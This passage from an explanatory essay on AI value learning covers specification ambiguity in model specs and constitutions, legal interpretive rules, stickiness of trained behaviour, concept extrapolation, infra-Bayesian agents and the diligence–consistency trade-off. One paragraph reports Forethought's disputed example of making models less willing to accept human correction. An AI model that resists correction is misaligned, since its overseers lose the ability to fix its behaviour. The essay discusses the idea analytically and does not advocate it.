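| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

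Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all fail, the document probably leaves no acceptable answer. Some of the cases they examined involved contradictory requirements. For example, the Model Spec required models to assume users mean well, but also to withhold information that could be dangerous.

In other cases, the judges disagreed about what a word meant. One parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied an otherwise accurate one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not, because leaving out well-established theories was a failure of factual accuracy. People could disagree about "factual" in the same way. Each pair of the three judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. This supports the claim that the wording is ambiguous, but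 it also makes the failure rates in the table less certain.

Disagreement between models is also an indirect sign of a defect in the specification. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may differ because of their training or abilities, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the specification shaped which model. A defect that every model happens to resolve in the same way would produce no disagreement.

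They therefore examined the text of OpenAI's Model Spec directly. They divided it into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority, because the document already states which rule takes precedence when their authority differs. They then used a language model to look for a concrete situation in which two rules apply and no behaviour satisfies both. The model had to show that the surrounding examples and exceptions didn't resolve the conflict.

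The model reported 13 possible inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to code that contains a syntax error and wants only code in reply. One rule requires leaving everything else unchanged, and another requires code to run. Xie and colleagues say that OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The search cost $11.12 per confirmed case, so companies could repeat it after every revision. But it looks for pairs of rules that conflict, so it can miss a single vague word such as "factual".

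### Borrowing from the law

Courts have long had to apply old words to new cases, and they use rules of interpretation to limit a judge's freedom. For example, a judge may keep to the narrow meaning of the text or read it broadly in light of its purpose. These rules are in effect standards for extending a concept, and the legal system has settled on some of them in advance. He et al. tested whether such rules make language models more consistent. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had five open models judge whether real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

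For the five principles that caused the most disagreement, they gave all the judges the same interpretive rule, chosen from twelve that were based on legal practice. This generally made the judges more consistent, though many of the rules helped with some principles and only a few helped with others. The experiment also supports the objection to Armstrong's proposal, because changing only the interpretive rule could reverse a judgement about the same principle and conversation.

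He and colleagues also had a model rewrite the wording of five principles. They measured disagreement among twelve interpretations as entropy in bits, which is 0 if all agree, 0.41 if one differs from the other eleven, and 1 if they split evenly. The averages for two of the principles were:

| Original principle | Entropy | Revised principle | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |
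| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |

The second revision substantially changes the principle's meaning, although most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in the chosen revisions. The original principle required responses to oppose slavery, so interpreters could disagree about whether a soup recipe met it. The new wording only requires responses not to promote slavery, and a soup recipe plainly meets that requirement. This removes a pointless dispute, but it also drops the duty to speak against slavery when the subject comes up. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its authors intended. If a concept was undefined, the rule's authors may have had no intention about the new case.

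### Why revising a principle is costly

Changing a sentence in a constitution doesn't change an already trained model. In constitutional AI, developers have to produce new criticisms, revisions and comparisons under the new wording and then train on them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes further obstacles in its essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*.

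Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so an old reading of "harm" could survive after the written principle had changed. In experiments that Forethought cites, a student model picked up its teacher's attitudes even after researchers had filtered out the examples that expressed them openly. Forethought expects narrow, visible behaviours to be easy to retrain and broad attitudes to be harder, but it admits that nobody knows how strong this effect is. A new meaning for "harm" would probably be among the harder changes, because it affects so many answers.

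The company may also resist changing the text. Its lawyers, engineers and managers have agreed on the current version, its training methods may depend on it, and its worst failures have already shown up over billions of conversations. A new version could fail in ways nobody has seen. Customers also get used to a model's behaviour, and other companies write software that relies on what it will refuse. If those users later rate new models by what they came to expect from the old ones, their feedback could help keep the old principle in place, much as the requests Bob makes as a believer keep him a believer.

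Forethought recommends preparing for important changes before they become urgent. A company can write alternative principles, build training data and tests for them, and try them on a small internal model. It should also take care when models gain a new ability, because the first behaviour people see may become the standard. Forethought's main example is making models less willing to accept human correction, a change it concedes is disputed. Being ready to make that change quickly could also lead a company to make it too early.

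Resistance to change can also protect a good principle. If the public knows that models are impartial about politicians and about the companies that built them, a government or company that wants a biased model has to break an established standard publicly.

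## Should a learner approximate an ideal or manage each change as it comes?

Designers of learners face a choice similar to that of a company deciding how often to revise a principle. If the company never revises it, it keeps its old mistakes, but if it revises the principle at every difficulty, it may lose what was good in it. Armstrong argued in 2020 for handling each change as it comes, and some of his reasons are stronger than others.

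### Armstrong's case against ideals

Armstrong's boldest argument is that a learner has no ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover a correct system of values and their opponents hope to construct one, but neither side has one that anyone could program. But people often recognise that one extension of a moral rule is better than another, so he would have learners work from such comparisons.

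This is a good objection to active inverse reward design, which looks for one "true" reward function. It is weaker against ideals of learning, such as Bayes' rule, which describe how to respond to evidence whether or not values have a final answer. Comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose a learner ranks three extensions of a concept, from best to worst, by simplicity (A, B, C), by consistency (B, C, A) and by caution (C, A, B). Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A learner that switches to another extension whenever most rankings place it higher will cycle through the three forever.

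Armstrong also argues that a learner needs to solve only the problems it meets. If people remove odd objects before a sorting robot sees them, the robot doesn't need a complete theory of rubes and bleggs. If nobody creates beings who want to be slaves, nobody has to decide how to treat them. This argument is convincing for the robot, but a powerful system's own choices determine which situations arise. It can't avoid creating such beings unless it can judge beforehand that they would be a problem. Armstrong told AXRP in 2022 that a definition of flourishing must extend adequately to all the strange futures an AI system could bring about, which is close to the general problem he had hoped to avoid.

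An ideal can also be too narrow, because a hypothesis class fixed in advance may exclude things the real world might allow, such as time travel or computations that no ordinary program can do. A step-by-step learner hasn't ruled these out, although it isn't guaranteed to cope with them.

His last objection is that an ideal learner doesn't detect that anything unusual has happened. AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics by the same reweighting it uses for everything else. An engineer could add an alarm that goes off when a lot of weight shifts, but the size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance. Reading a random six-digit number supplies about 20 bits of evidence, as much as the quantum theory needed to match the classical one in the earlier example. The alarm would have to respond to changes that affect a valued concept, and AIXI has no record of which parts of its programs correspond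 to that concept.

### What an ideal provides

An ideal defines success, so researchers can prove how far a learner falls short of it. Armstrong's account of a "natural" restatement is too imprecise for such a proof. When the host of the AXRP podcast asked him about theoretical results, he described constructions instead of error bounds.

Some proofs hold even if every hypothesis is false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests thinking of hypotheses as experts and of their probabilities as how much the learner trusts them. If an expert starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the learner's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that expert's by at most about 10, however long the run. But even the best expert may predict poorly. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. The coin actually gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on,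 doubling the run each time. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it favours that side for roughly the first third of the next run, no matter how many runs it has seen. The guarantees are weaker for actions because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

Bayesian learning also has the advantage that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. The step-by-step machine's goal depended on whether it recorded colour or shape first, but a Bayesian learner with one prior over both rules would reach the same beliefs either way.

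Defenders of ideals can also argue that any change of concept is an ordinary Bayesian update if the set of possibilities is large enough. A learner that allowed from the start for "happy" meaning either the smile or the caption can update as usual when the two stop appearing together. Armstrong accepts this as a description. He told AXRP that he wants concept extrapolation to be something that "could be Bayesian in retrospect", because theorems show that agents that can't be described this way run into trouble.

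### The missing feature

He answers that the redescription assumes the feature that was missing. Designers can write a prior that includes both smiles and captions once they know the two can separate, but the hard part is thinking of that distinction in the first place. On AXRP he called a prior fixed in advance "a bit of a cheat", and said that having the right extension among the candidates was a bigger challenge than choosing it.

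Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) raise a related problem about science in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*. They observe that most Bayesian accounts use hypotheses of the form "this theory is true at all times". Such accounts could add hypotheses in which different theories hold at different times, but the number of hypotheses quickly becomes too large to calculate with. With two theories and 20 periods, there are already 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories.

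That figure is much lower if changes are rare. With at most one change, there are only 40 histories: 2 without a change, and 2 for each of the 19 points where one could happen. A learner can manage 40 hypotheses, but it can only form them if it has both theories. The missing theory is therefore a bigger problem than the number of hypotheses, which supports Armstrong's answer.

Armstrong's method also needs a prior. Filan asked him what happens if a learner averages "human happiness matters tomorrow as it does today" with "it matters equally in the opposite direction". The two cancel, and the learner becomes indifferent. Armstrong dismissed the reversal, as he had with the bank balance. When Filan suggested that this amounts to a prior over concepts, Armstrong said one could come from a preference for simplicity and from what people say about how their own values should develop. His prior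 is smaller than the ideal learner's, because his learner only has to weigh the continuations of a concept it already has, after a new feature has appeared, while the ideal learner has to weigh every possible feature before it has seen any.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have tried to repair the ideal instead. They introduced their theory, infra-Bayesianism, in a series of posts that began in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy described it on AXRP (2021) as a framework for reinforcement learning without realizability.

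An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability to each outcome of an action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Any distribution in the set may apply at each step, and which one applies may depend on what the agent has done. A hypothesis can therefore be true while leaving much of the world undescribed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can predict other cars partly from physics and common habits, but not from the quirks of each driver. The agent judges an action by its worst expected reward over the set of distributions.

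They measure the agent against the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis allows. In the picture-collecting example, taking a picture earned +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and skipping it earned 0. Suppose the agent observes only the caption and considers two hypotheses about pictures captioned "HAPPY":

- **Narrow:** taking one always has an expected reward of at least 0.8.
- **Wide:** the expected reward can be anything from −1 to +1.

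As long as smiles and captions go together, both hypotheses are true, and an agent with low regret must average close to 0.8 or better. If the phone app arrives and every later picture shows an unsmiling face, only the wide hypothesis is true of the whole run. Under that hypothesis, the best average the agent can guarantee is 0, by skipping, so over a long run it must average about 0 or better. The agent is therefore protected against large losses even if it did not foresee the app.

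The agent still hasn't learned about smiles. If smiling and unsmiling faces come in random order, then whatever ranges its hypotheses contain, it can do no better than the Q-learning agent that saw only captions. Appel and Kosoy also assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and observation, so their theory covers uncertainty about the world but not about what "happy" means. The theory still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one hypothesis must always contain the real probabilities.

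The mathematics has advanced quickly. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds for repeated one-step choices and listed reinforcement learning as a possible extension. A year later, Appel and Kosoy covered reinforcement learning in separate episodes with a finite table of states. Their bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas an earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power. For a million episodes, ignoring other factors, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its regret bound.

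Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one test it chose repeatedly between two arms, which paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agent started with one. The table gives the median regret of each, with the Bayesian agent always choosing the arm it expected to pay most:

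| Share of worlds that were risky | Bayesian agent's starting probability of a risky world | Regret, Bayesian | Regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution saved about 600 points when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, and lost about 39 when the prior was right and the world was usually safe. An agent would lose those 39 points by choosing the lower-scoring arm in 99 of 100 rounds. Even after the cautious agent has found out which arm scores higher, it must always treat that arm as a possible trap.

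The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's set. Even the badly wrong prior gave risky worlds a 1% probability, so the Bayesian agent could recover after a single disaster. Aryal and colleagues also limit their agent to problems without states and to small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

A forum commenter has pointed out another difficulty with value learning. The reward function that makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent always plans for the worst case, the rewards that produce good behaviour may look strange to people, who then can't easily check or correct what it has learned.

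### Diligence and consistency

Infra-Bayesian agents handle change by expecting it. Other learners must decide how quickly to believe that a change has happened, and Kummerfeld and Danks prove that two good properties of such learners conflict.

They take the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery in 1992 as a warning. Scientists estimated the number of fish by dividing how much fishermen caught for a given effort by a constant. The method worked from 1962 to 1974. Then fishermen got better equipment and knew the area better, and the shrinking population gathered in dense pockets, so the same effort caught a larger share of the fish. If that share doubles, dividing by the old constant gives twice the true number. Two scientific surveys contradicted the estimates, but the scientists averaged the figures and still greatly overestimated the stock.

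The first property, consistency, means that if the right model never changes, the probability that the method's answer lies within any chosen distance of that model approaches 1 as data accumulate. The second, diligence, roughly means that a change can make the method's answers wrong for only a limited time. Formally, for any change from one model to another and any chosen distance, there must be a fixed number of new observations after which the method has at least some fixed positive chance of being within that distance of the new model. This number must not depend on how much old data came first.

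The plain average of all measurements is consistent, but it isn't diligent, because it takes longer to adjust to a change after a million old measurements than after a thousand. An average of only the last 100 measurements is diligent, but it never stops fluctuating, so it isn't consistent. Plain averaging and a fixed step size differed in the same way in the Q-learning example.

An example with a coin shows why no method can have both properties. Suppose a consistent method has seen a long run of flips from a fair coin. Somebody then swaps in a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and flips it ten times.

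1. Any sequence of ten flips could also have come from the fair coin. The sequence that most favours the new coin is ten heads, which is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as probable with the new coin as with the fair one.
2. The chance that the method now abandons "fair" is therefore at most 357 times the chance that it would have done so after ten more fair flips.
3. Consistency makes the chance after fair flips approach zero as the first run gets longer. Once it is one in a million, the method has at most a 0.04% chance of responding to the new coin.
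4. A longer first run pushes this below any positive number. The same argument works for 100 or 1,000 new flips with a larger multiplier, so no fixed number is enough, and the method is not diligent.

The proof requires at least one pair of models in which everything possible under the new model was also possible under the old. It fails if one coin is two-headed and the other two-tailed, because a single flip then shows that something has changed. Kummerfeld and Danks think few realistic problems are like this. Their theorem covers statistical estimation, and they only conjecture that it extends to nearly all scientific inference.

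The conflict can matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. In the earlier physics example, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses included a dated switch needed about 65 readings to accept a change that came after 1,000. If the change came after a million readings, specifying the date would take about 10 more bits, and the learner would need about 70 readings. The learner still isn't diligent, since its delay depends on the amount of old data, but the delay grows by only about five readings. A plain average's delay would grow a thousandfold. As before, the learner must already have the new theory among its hypotheses.

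The theorem applies only to methods that keep choosing from the same set of models. Scientists can get around it by adding the factor that changed, as when a model of a light switch is expanded to include the power supply. Kummerfeld and Danks note that this requires new data and that there is arguably no general way to tell which factor matters. Armstrong's learner has the same difficulty when it needs a new feature.

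Diligence carries a risk for a learner of values that the fishery scientists didn't face, because somebody may be trying to mislead the learner. Whoever controls 100 labels in a row completely controls an average of the last 100, even if the learner has seen a million honest ones. A consistent learner resists such an attack better, but for the same reason it is slow to notice when people really have changed their minds. Kummerfeld and Danks recommend weighing the harm of missing a change against the harm of detecting one that didn't happen. When the learner is learning values, that comparison is partly a moral judgement.

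### How small losses compound

A learner that extends its concept at every change can also drift without ever making a large mistake. Suppose each new version changes the answer on a random 5% of cases, and no case ever returns to its original answer. After 20 steps, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of cases still have their original answer, and after 50 steps about 8% do.

The result depends on how the changes overlap:

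| Which cases change at each step | Agreement with the original after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| The same 5% every time, always to a new answer | 95% |
| A random 5%, with only "yes" and "no" as answers | 56% |
| A random 5%, never back to the original answer | 36% |
| A different 5% every time | 0% |

The figure in the second row is higher than in the third because a later change can restore the original answer, but 56% is little better than chance. In every row, someone who compared each version only with the previous one would see 95% agreement every time.

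Armstrong advises checking against the training data because a chain of natural extensions may not be natural as a whole. This check limits this drift. If every version has to match the original labels on at least 95% of the training cases, it can disagree with them on at most 5% of those cases, whether after 20 steps or 2,000.

The limit doesn't extend to new cases. "Smile" and "caption" both match every label in the captioned faces, so a learner could switch between them at each step and score 100% every time. To find the problem, it has to look for other rules that fit the same labels.

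Not all drift is a loss. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension, which he gave on AXRP, is the move from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He acknowledges that the result seems to contradict what the authors wrote and intended, but he sees a fairly direct connection between the two. A learner that had to stay within 5% of the authors' own judgements about who could vote would have rejected it. To allow that extension and still prevent decay, the learner would have to compare new versions of the concept with the reasons behind the original labels, which the labels alone don't record.
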